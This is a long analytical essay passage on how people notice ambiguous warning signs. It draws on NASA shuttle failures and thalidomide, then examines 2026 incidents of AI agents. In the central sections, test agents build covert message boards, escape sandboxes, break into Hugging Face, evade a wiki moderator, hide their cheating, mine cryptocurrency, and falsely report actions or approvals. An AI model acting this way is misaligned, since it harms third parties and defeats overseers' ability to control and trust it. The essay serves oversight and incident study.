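The board judged that NASA could have attempted a rescue with another shuttle, *Atlantis*, if it had discovered the damage early. This contradicted a senior manager's remark during the flight that nobody could do much about foam damage anyway, which would have meant the pictures had little value. The rescue would have been risky and might have failed, but even a small chance of saving seven people was worth far more than the trouble of taking photographs.

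In *Facing Ambiguous Threats* (2006), Michael Roberto, Richard Bohmer and Amy Edmondson use the space shuttle *Columbia* as their main example of a threat that may or may not lead to harm. They argue that organisations tend to play such threats down and wait, because acting will certainly take time and resources, while the harm may never happen. They advise organisations to briefly take the threat more seriously than the evidence warrants while people run quick tests that need few resources. This is sensible when a test takes as little effort as a photograph, but it is harder to do when hundreds of ambiguous signs arrive every week.

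### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a shuttle landing with a burnt O-ring. The system may be robust or may have escaped harm by luck, and experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest that people too readily assume it is robust.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) describes an experiment in which participants assessed the manager of a fictional spacecraft project. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Some participants read that the mission had gone well. Others read that the flaw had caused a problem, but that the craft had survived because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. A third group read that the craft had been lost. Participants judged the manager whose craft survived by luck much as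 they judged the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose craft was lost, though all three had made the same decisions.

In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain. Driving through it carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those told that the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those told nothing about them.

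Participants in both groups said they accepted the 40% figure, although a driver who had survived several storms could reasonably have suspected it was too high. The earlier escapes apparently made the same risk feel more tolerable without changing anyone's estimate of it. The participants were only imagining driving a rover and had nothing to lose, so people responsible for a real one might be more careful.

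A run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Challenger*'s last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the first 24 would all have succeeded about 38% of the time. Even with a 10% chance per flight, they would all have succeeded about one time in 12. So nobody could tell from the earlier successes alone whether the shuttle was fairly safe or very dangerous, and the damaged rings were much better evidence of danger than the landings were of safety.

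Near misses can also make people more careful. In later experiments, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that the effect depends on how people see the event. People took more risks afterwards if they saw it as a disaster that had not happened, and fewer if they saw it as one that had almost happened. An organisation that records an agent's odd act only as "no harm done" encourages people to see it the first way. It would be more useful to record why there was no harm, since a safeguard that worked will probably work again, but a coincidence may not be repeated.

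### The drug that Frances Kelsey held back

People in organisations sometimes act on faint signs. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied for US approval to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the Food and Drug Administration a month earlier. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and sent the application back each time the company submitted it.

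In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor who suspected that thalidomide was causing numbness and tingling in patients' hands and feet. The sign was ambiguous because it concerned a handful of people who had taken the drug for a long time. Kelsey asked the company, Merrell, about it, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell contacted her and her superiors about 50 times to press for approval.

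In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. A few were American, because Merrell had given the drug to doctors for trials, but it never went on general sale in the United States. Kelsey had stopped it because its maker could not answer reasonable questions about a lesser harm, although she had not predicted the birth defects.

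Kelsey was in a different position from the engineers at NASA. The law required Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe, so gaps in the evidence counted against the company, whereas at NASA they weakened the engineers' own case. Kelsey was also personally responsible for the application and could delay it without first convincing a meeting, and her superiors supported her. She held out even though Merrell could point to the large numbers of people in other countries who had long been taking the drug with apparent success.

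Delay also did the public little harm in this case, because other sedatives were available. Equally strict reviewers have presumably held back drugs that would have saved lives, and the patients who might have benefited rarely find out. The same bias affects the shuttle cases, which investigators studied closely because they ended in disaster. NASA waived many other requirements without losing a crew, and a manager who grounded the fleet over every one would never have launched anything. Demanding proof of safety makes most sense when a pause would do little damage and the harm from continuing would be hard to undo.

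## What did people do when AI agents behaved oddly in 2026?

In the two best-documented cases from 2026, people noticed AI agents behaving oddly and responded, but underestimated the problem. Engineers at OpenAI repaired a server that its agents had taken over, and the moderator of DseWiki deleted pages. Neither response stopped the agents from working together without permission. OpenAI worked out what had happened nearly eight weeks after the first known sighting of the odd behaviour, and by then its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

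### A message board inside OpenAI

The fullest account of the break-in is the technical report OpenAI published in late August. The company trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. But many of these agents could install software from the same internal server and leave files there.

On 8 May, an agent got stuck on a spreadsheet task because it needed files from the internet that it could not access. While trying to get them, it left a file on the shared server. Four days later, another agent with a similar problem left a note asking whoever had the missing file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own, turning the server into a message board. Requests for missing files are among the most harmless kinds of odd behaviour, and the agents wrote them because OpenAI had accidentally set them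 tasks they could not finish.

By 26 May agents had used information from the board to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI describes this in one sentence of a 38-page report, without explaining what the team concluded or whether they told anyone. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the team explained the behaviour away, reported it to someone who did nothing, or left it to others.

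### An alert, and advice to carry on

On 26 June agents took control of the shared server during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to see the most the models could do. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries many entry points on a network to see which respond. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

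If this account is right, the responders correctly identified the agents, the test and the message board, but misjudged how serious the situation was. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so they may not have found an alert during one very surprising. That would explain their response to the port sweep better than their response to the message board, since each agent was supposed to do its own task.

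Stopping the test would probably have done little damage, because OpenAI could have run it again later with some delay and extra computing time. The company has since begun writing rules about which behaviour staff must escalate and who can halt a test, which suggests that the people on call in June had little guidance.

### A repair and a restart

The agents kept using the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found a user account and several storage areas that nobody had authorised, and add-on programs that could run commands. They concluded that someone or something had gained full control of the server. Within about a day they had taken the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, put a rebuilt version online and told the software's maker about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

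As a response to a compromised server, this was quick and fairly thorough. But OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much it mattered that agents were communicating. Responders had found the board eight days before, but the information had not reached the people who most needed it. The responders repaired the server and let the agents back onto it.

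Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness, and later that day they set up a new message board. Many of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. The model had trained during the weeks when the earlier board was in use, and OpenAI believes that training had rewarded this kind of improvised cooperation. If so, the model had already learned the habit, and rebuilding the server could not have removed it. Leaving the board alone in May would then have done more damage than anyone could have seen by inspecting the board.

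### How OpenAI found out

The growth of the new board is clearer because outsiders examined it. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never joined the board.

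The odd behaviour built up over two months, but the worst of the damage happened in less than a day. Agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face computer on 11 July, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several of the company's systems.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity connected with OpenAI's shared server, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server. When the two companies compared these details,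 they realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

Luck helped OpenAI make the connection to the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July came from an unrelated incident, in which agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer, although Hugging Face might also have traced the server's name and called OpenAI first.

Also on 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found material that earlier agents from another test had left on the server, and used it to regain control. The earlier agents had already done most of the work of breaking in.

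### What OpenAI says it missed

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It explains that agents can behave in new ways that fit neither its safety nor its security procedures. This is plausible, because a security team knows how to handle a compromised server and a research team knows how to handle a model that cheats on a test, but agents that compromise a server in order to cheat on a test concern both teams. Each team might easily leave the problem to the other.

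After the break-in, the company also searched its records of what agents wrote while working on their tasks. In one of the training runs behind the experimental model, the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Anyone who had only counted incidents would have seen little change.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but it is much easier to design a monitor that catches a known incident than one that catches the next. The number of false alarms the monitor raises in an ordinary week would be more informative. An alert would also not have been enough on its own, since the staff who received the one on 27 June let the test continue.

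### How much the investigators could check

The outside investigation does not cover the period that matters most for establishing who noticed what. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents during training and the way OpenAI ran its own investigation. The account of what staff saw in May and advised on 27 June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, but it has an interest in how its staff's decisions look.

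Even within that week, the investigators could not see everything. They had about 1,300 records of agents at work, far too many to read, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, and a small share of the relevant messages was missing from the data. OpenAI could also remove anything it had not already made public, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

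They also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and say this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, which are unflattering to OpenAI, but readers should bear this concern in mind when judging the tone.

### The wiki

The DseWiki case happened during the same weeks. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline based on the findings of the researchers who discovered the case. On 11 May, agents posted test edits on another wiki. On 24 May, they began posting lists of links on DseWiki, and on 2 June the moderator noticed and started cleaning up.

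The agents were working on timed research tasks, such as looking up wages in US census data. According to KIberblick's *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026), the time allowed for an answer fell from 65 seconds to as little as 13, and later groups of agents received the same questions as earlier ones. An answer that one agent left on the wiki could therefore be the one a later agent needed.

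Willison calls the early pages spam, and the moderator's deletions suggest that the moderator thought so too, perhaps with doubts that nobody recorded. In early June, it was sensible to conclude that the pages were spam.

By the third week of June, there was much better evidence that this was not ordinary spam. Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026) reports that some used names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Spam programs rarely adapt so closely to the person deleting their posts, but on 19 June the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ so that the moderator would reach them last.

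But the moderator would have struggled to spot these clues. At the peak, agents added about 400 pages a day and the moderator deleted about 100. Someone that far behind tends to work down a list without reading each page. According to KIberblick, the agents created about 4,600 pages in six weeks, compared with the 2,640 the wiki's human contributors had created over 25 years.

The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, but the tasks may have ended on their own. The timeline in noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* includes visits on 26 June from 33 internet addresses attributable to OpenAI. Nearly all of the edits had come from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, so these visits do not appear to be part of the same activity. They may mean that OpenAI staff were looking at the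 wiki more than two months before the public heard about it, but they could also have come from an automated process.

### Who recognised the agents, and how

Two of the researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity in late August while searching for signs of unauthorised agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. The Hugging Face break-in had prompted the search. They asked another company's AI model what kinds of website to check, and its suggestions included early wikis. They published their findings on 4 September.

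The researchers had a large advantage over the moderator. They were already looking for AI agents, and by August the public knew that OpenAI's agents had built a message board inside the company. In June, hardly anyone outside OpenAI had reason to suspect agents of doing this. The same name or odd reply on a wiki page was therefore much more suspicious to the researchers than it would have been to a volunteer deleting pages after work.

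The press gave several figures for the number of edits, mostly because people counted different things. KIberblick sorts them out:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 | Posts on six wikis from 11 May to 2 July, according to the researchers |
| More than 15,000 | Edits to DseWiki, as reported by Reuters |
| 14,666 | Edits in the data the researchers published |
| 13,403 | Edits to DseWiki in the published data |

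Reports differ on how much was posted to DseWiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) attributes all 18,000 messages to it, while noze puts the wiki's total at roughly 17,000 edits. By either count, most of the edits came in the week from 16 June, two weeks after the moderator had started treating the pages as something to delete.

OpenAI said that it had not been able to review the researchers' report before publication, and that it had been open and worked with outsiders in good faith. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, it also disputed that the activity was hacking. But an expert quoted by medianet thought the agents' attempts to manipulate the site counted as attempted hacking.

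On the day the story broke, Helmut Leitner, who runs the wiki from Graz in Austria, announced that people would now need a password to edit it. A password would probably have kept the agents out in June too, so the moderator could have protected the wiki even if everyone still thought they were spammers. Recognizing them as AI agents mattered more for everyone else, because a public report in June that AI agents were coordinating on an open website might have led other people, perhaps including some at OpenAI, to take the message board more seriously.

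### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

A smaller case involves ROME, an experimental agent described in *Let It Flow*, a paper by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The events took place before 2026, but most people heard about them that year. Early one morning, a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the servers where the team was training the agent. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computing to earn digital money.

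The team at first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals, during different training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its records of the agent's actions and found that the traffic behind them coincided with the agent using its tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks called for this.

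The team's account does not give the time from first alert to diagnosis, so this case is hard to compare with the others on speed. But it helped the team that the alerts and the agent's records belonged to the same people, and that the mining used up expensive processors they wanted for something else.

### The three cases compared

| | OpenAI's message board | DseWiki | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Notes between agents, a security alert, a crashed server | Lists of links, then thousands of new pages | Firewall alerts from training servers |
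| Innocent or ordinary reading | Probably normal activity for a hacking test, then a server that needed repair | Spam | A network fault or an outside attacker |
| Who saw it | An internal team, on-call staff and incident responders | A volunteer moderator | The team training the agent |
| Delay before someone understood it | Nearly eight weeks | About twelve weeks | Unknown |
| What ended it | Staff stopped the tests after another alert | The agents stopped on 22 June and again on 2 July; the reason is unconfirmed | The team traced the traffic to the agent |

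In all three cases, people understood what was happening after they combined information from different sources. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials, the ROME team compared alerts with its training records, and the wiki researchers connected strange pages with a break-in they had read about. Examining a single page or alert more closely would probably have helped much less.

The cases give mixed support to the idea that people explain odd behaviour away. The moderator and the ROME team apparently did so at first. At OpenAI, the staff who investigated on 27 June seem to have understood much of what the agents were doing and considered it tolerable. This is closer to how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings, although nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone formally accepted the risk. Several groups at the company saw some of the activity, so bystander effects may also have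 contributed, but there is no direct evidence of them.

Three cases also cannot show how often people respond well, because a researcher who sees an agent leave an odd note, stops the run and fixes the task probably won't write a long report about it.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

Many news reports and commentators called OpenAI's agents "rogue". The technology blog Techdirt and the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio object that the word misdescribes engineering failures. Newport is similarly sceptical.

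Much of the evidence supports them. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so the trouble was concentrated in tasks that may have been broken. Training had rewarded agents for cheating and for persisting, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, running agents in the set-up used for one of those products reduced their tendency to compromise systems by more than 99%.

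The agents also misunderstood their situation. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed the test. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got the answers. The attack on Hugging Face grew largely out of their efforts to learn more about that system and fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for ready-made solutions, but in both accounts they were trying to pass a test and had no grievance against Hugging Face.

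Still, the term "engineering failure" does not fully describe what happened. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their task, and they worked hard to hide how they had cheated. An ordinary engineering failure, such as a bridge collapsing because of a design error, does not involve this kind of concealment. One agent also wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, and it is easy to see why people describe such behavior in livelier terms.

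The dispute is partly about blame. "Rogue" can suggest that the agents were responsible and the company was merely unlucky, while "engineering failure" keeps attention on the people who set the tasks and decided to carry on. That is a good reason to avoid "rogue" when discussing responsibility, but it doesn't settle what the agents were doing. Writing about the wiki, noze similarly argues that containment designers have to defend against the behaviour whether it comes from something like a desire or from statistical patterns.

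Whether people call odd behaviour an engineering failure or a revolt, they need to notice it early, because either can build up unnoticed. But the label may affect what they do next. On 5 July OpenAI's responders treated the problem as a broken server and fixed it well, but the agents then resumed work and did much the same thing again. Staff who think only in terms of engineering faults may never ask why so many agents were using the server in that way. People who expect AI to go rogue as in films are unlikely to suspect a long list of links on an old wiki. Staff would do better to write down what the agents did, such as "agents in separate tests are exchanging messages", before deciding what to call it.

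### What hindsight makes look clearer

A timeline written afterwards leaves out most of the signs that turned out not to matter. OpenAI does not say how many alerts its staff dealt with in the week of 27 June or how many came from hacking tests. Their advice looks careless if there were three alerts, but it is much easier to understand if there were three hundred and all the others were harmless.

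OpenAI's report may also describe the activity more clearly than responders understood it at the time. It says that responders in June linked the activity to an "improvised message board", but it was written about two months later, when everyone involved knew what the board had led to. In June the responders may have seen some oddly named files and had only a rough idea of their purpose.

OpenAI found some of the earliest signs only later. It now dates the first file that agents left on the server to 20 April, before anyone is known to have noticed anything. It also found the rise in serious communication between agents by rechecking millions of records with improved methods once it knew what to look for. Nobody had this information in May, though the company could have collected some of it.

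Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI stopped the tests in early July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. To prevent the attack, staff would probably have had to find out why agents in separate tests were cooperating and keep the tests stopped until they had dealt with it. That would have been a much bigger decision than pausing one run, and in June the only known damage was to OpenAI's own server.

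The wiki moderator's mistake, if it was one, looks worse now that people know who wrote the pages. Before June 2026, a moderator who suspected a swarm of AI agents behind each new batch of spam would have been wrong almost every time, and would have had even less time to delete the spam.

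## How much odd autonomous behaviour is there, and how much goes unseen?

Nobody knows how often AI agents behave oddly. Public counts include only what somebody noticed, thought worth reporting and could document. They show that such behaviour happens in ordinary use, but are a poor guide to how common it is or how fast it is growing.

### What the best-known count includes

In late August 2026 the Guardian reported a rise in incidents of AI escaping its users' control. The figures came from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026.

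*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects incidents of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend, and of related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction. The researchers search X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mention an AI system, contain words suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. One AI model discards the clearly irrelevant posts, and a stronger one scores the rest from 0 to 9. A post counts if it scores at least 5, which requires clear evidence and no equally plausible mundane explanation.

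| Stage (12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026) | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 698 |

In one incident, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released it, and then said the message had come from the user. In another, an agent that had lost access to a chat service took over a different agent's account and kept posting. Most of the 698 incidents were milder, with 516 scoring 5. Only one scored 8, in which an agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer, and none scored 9.

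It is hard to tell how many of the 895 posts were wrongly included. On a test set of 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with two expert reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other. But fewer than 1 in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so even a tiny error rate could account for many of them. If the model wrongly accepted 0.2% of the other posts, about 365 of the 895 would be false reports, or two-fifths. A test on 52 posts is too small to rule that out, although the researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt.

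The observatory must also miss a great deal. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) points out that someone has to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and post it publicly. Most of the people who posted incidents this year were software developers. Many other people work under confidentiality rules or do not use X. The observatory would almost certainly have missed DseWiki in June, because the moderator took the pages for spam and had no conversation with an AI to share.

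### Is the rise real?

The number of recorded incidents depends on four things:

recorded incidents = agent tasks × share that go wrong × share that people post × share that the scorer accepts

A rise in any of them raises the total, but only the second would mean that agents were behaving worse.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of their study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. If growing attention accounts for a 1.7-fold rise, a rise of about 2.9-fold remains. People giving agents three times as much work would explain the remaining rise, even if the agents behaved as before. That is quite possible, since OpenClaw and several models built for agent work came out during those months.

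The number of posts is also a crude measure of attention. Someone who has read about an agent deleting files may be more likely to take a screenshot when it happens to them, so the evidence in posts could improve without any change in the agents. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. Their statistical tests show only that the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

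The July figure looks less dramatic beside the earlier ones:

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | a little over 150 | about 5 |
| July 2026 | more than 300 | about 10 |

July may well have been the highest calendar month, as the headlines said, because the earlier peak was split between February and March. But the daily rate was about the same as during that peak, so the near-doubling was mostly a recovery from a quiet June. The observatory may also have changed its methods since the spring, which would make the comparison less reliable. News of the Hugging Face break-in also came out in July, which could have prompted more people to post.

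The observatory says that a growing proportion of incidents are more severe, based on how much deception or misalignment they involve, Eastern Eye reports. This is slightly better evidence of a real change, because people who were only paying more attention would probably report more trivial cases. But users may have stopped posting minor cases once these no longer surprised anyone.

### What counts as one incident

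Other counts give very different totals, partly because they use different units. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page treats the whole wiki affair, with its thousands of edits, as a single incident. The OECD's monitor, which automatically gathers cases from the news, has at least three entries for the same affair. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, but the edits began in May 2026. The third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the wiki affair with the attack on Hugging Face.

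These collections also cover every kind of AI incident, including fraud and cheating by people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July, less than half the number the observatory recorded in July alone. The OECD monitor lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards and shows that they have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could fall simply because journalists are writing more about AI.

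METR counts far fewer. Its catalogue lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its users' intentions. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its records, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But an agent that hid its tracks effectively would be unlikely to appear in such a catalogue, and METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

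The companies have seen much more than outsiders have. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) relays an Axios report from late September that OpenAI and Anthropic, along with outside researchers, were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. An "episode" may be much smaller than an incident in a public database, so the two counts can't be used to calculate what share the public has missed. Still, the gap suggests that public counts depend at least as much on what companies choose to disclose as on what their agents do.

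### The search for further websites

The search that followed the German wiki case shows how a count can grow once people know what to look for. The first report came out on Friday 4 September. Within hours, commenters on *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a forum post about it, were naming other wikis. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six individuals or groups had investigated by the following Wednesday, and that all those they spoke to put the number of further sites above ten.

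| Who searched | Sites with likely agent activity |
|---|---|
| Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer | at least 10 |
| Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers | at least 14 |
| Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit | 18 |
| The group that first reported the DseWiki activity | 23 |

These lists overlap, so their numbers cannot be added together. The group that made the original discovery also added ten of the sites to its published report.

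The searchers mostly looked for traces like those on DseWiki: identical strings of text, similar usernames, and answers to the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Axios reported that one volunteer gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it do the searching. Some investigators also traced activity to internet addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

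Many of the sites were as neglected as DseWiki. They included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made nearly 30 edits to the chemistry wiki between May and July. They also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. The agents wrote database queries and somebody's access key into these requests, which a public statistics page logged.

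Much of this remains unconfirmed. Satter and Seetharaman could not verify each site. When Axios reported on the volunteers, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, and nobody had traced most of the new sites to a particular company. Matching text is reasonable evidence that the same group of agents was responsible, but people can copy text, and coincidental matches become more likely as searchers check more of the web.

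### Estimating what nobody has found

Sydney Von Arx, whose group made the original discovery, told Satter and Seetharaman, "We have no idea how much is out there." Ecologists approach this kind of problem with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

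The same reasoning works with two lists of websites. If one team finds *n*₁ sites, another finds *n*₂, and *m* sites appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team finds 20 sites and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The first team has found two-thirds of the second team's sites, so it has probably found about two-thirds of all the sites. That puts the total at about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain unfound. If they had only five sites in common, the estimate would be 60, with 30 still to find, so a small overlap suggests that the teams have missed many sites.

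The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every site is equally easy to find, but neither assumption holds here. The investigators worked from the same published data with similar methods, and some shared their results publicly. A public wiki that keeps its full history was also much easier to find than a site that keeps no record of visitors.

Both problems make the overlap too large and the estimate too low, and the error can be large. Suppose there are 100 sites, 25 easy to find and 75 hard. Each of two teams has an 80% chance of finding any easy site and a 4% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team finds 23 sites, and about 16 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 33. The teams have found about 30 sites between them, so they would conclude that about three were left, when there were actually about 70.

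Most investigators of the wiki case identified a common core of sites. That agreement makes those sites more credible, but it is little reason to think that the search is almost complete. Mistaken finds, in contrast, make the total look larger than it is, because a site that one team wrongly attributes to agents will probably not appear on anyone else's list. Site owners can also delete evidence between searches.

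Any undiscovered sites used by the same agents are probably small, because investigators found the largest known site first and most of those they found later contained only a handful of posts. This inference does not extend to agents working on other tasks or run by other companies, which may have left no text that matches.

A random sample would give a better estimate, at least for one type of site. If researchers checked 200 wikis chosen at random from 10,000 and found agents' posts on two, they could estimate that about 100 of the 10,000 had such posts. With only two finds, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to about 360, but the estimate would not depend on what other searchers had already found.

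### What appears when people look closely

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks with a small group of live agents that had email accounts and a chat service. The researchers saw the agents obey people who were not their owners, reveal private information and use computing resources without limit.

In one case, someone other than its owner asked an agent to keep a secret and delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset its whole local email set-up and reported success, although the message was still on the provider's server.

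Cases like these are good evidence that a few agents can fail in many different ways in a short time, and that some failures are noticed only when a person checks the result. But they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because many of the researchers were trying to cause trouble, the researchers chose which cases to write up, and the study didn't count the uneventful tasks for comparison.

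### Wikipedia's quarrelling bots

Odd behaviour can also go unexamined even when the record is complete and public. Wikipedia has long used bots, simple programs that do routine jobs such as repairing links, and it logs every edit. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues examined ten years of these logs in 13 languages and found that some bots had been undoing each other's edits for years. Over the decade, the average bot on the English Wikipedia undid other bots' edits 105 times, while the average human editor undid other humans' edits about three times.

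Many of the edits were to links between articles on the same subject in different languages. The bots followed different rules and could not recognise a dispute. Readers would hardly have noticed, and each bot's operators could see that it was doing its job. The activity continued for a long time without doing much damage, which is a reason not to assume that persistent odd behaviour becomes dangerous.

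The bots may not even have been in conflict. Geiger and Halfaker re-examined the logs later in 2017, reading the discussions around the edits as well as counting them. They concluded that the overwhelming majority of these reversals were routine and often cooperative work. When somebody renames an article twice, for example, bots have to update links that other bots correctly set after the first renaming. Tsvetkova's team had counted the edits accurately, but nobody could tell from the count alone whether anything was wrong.

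### Anecdotes and intentions

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of research on AI scheming, which they compare with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan, some people thought she had invented a word, though she may just have been naming the water and the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of the signing imitated the teachers or followed their prompts.

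Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming. They say researchers read human motives into behaviour, rely on striking anecdotes, and often lack a clear theory or a comparison condition. Several of these critics work at the AI Security Institute, which also funds the observatory, so both sides of the dispute include people who worry about AI.

Counts of acts are least affected by this criticism, because the number of edits on DseWiki and the deletion of a database do not depend on the agents' intentions. One well-documented case is also enough to show that something can happen, and the main findings of *Agents of Chaos* require no more than that.

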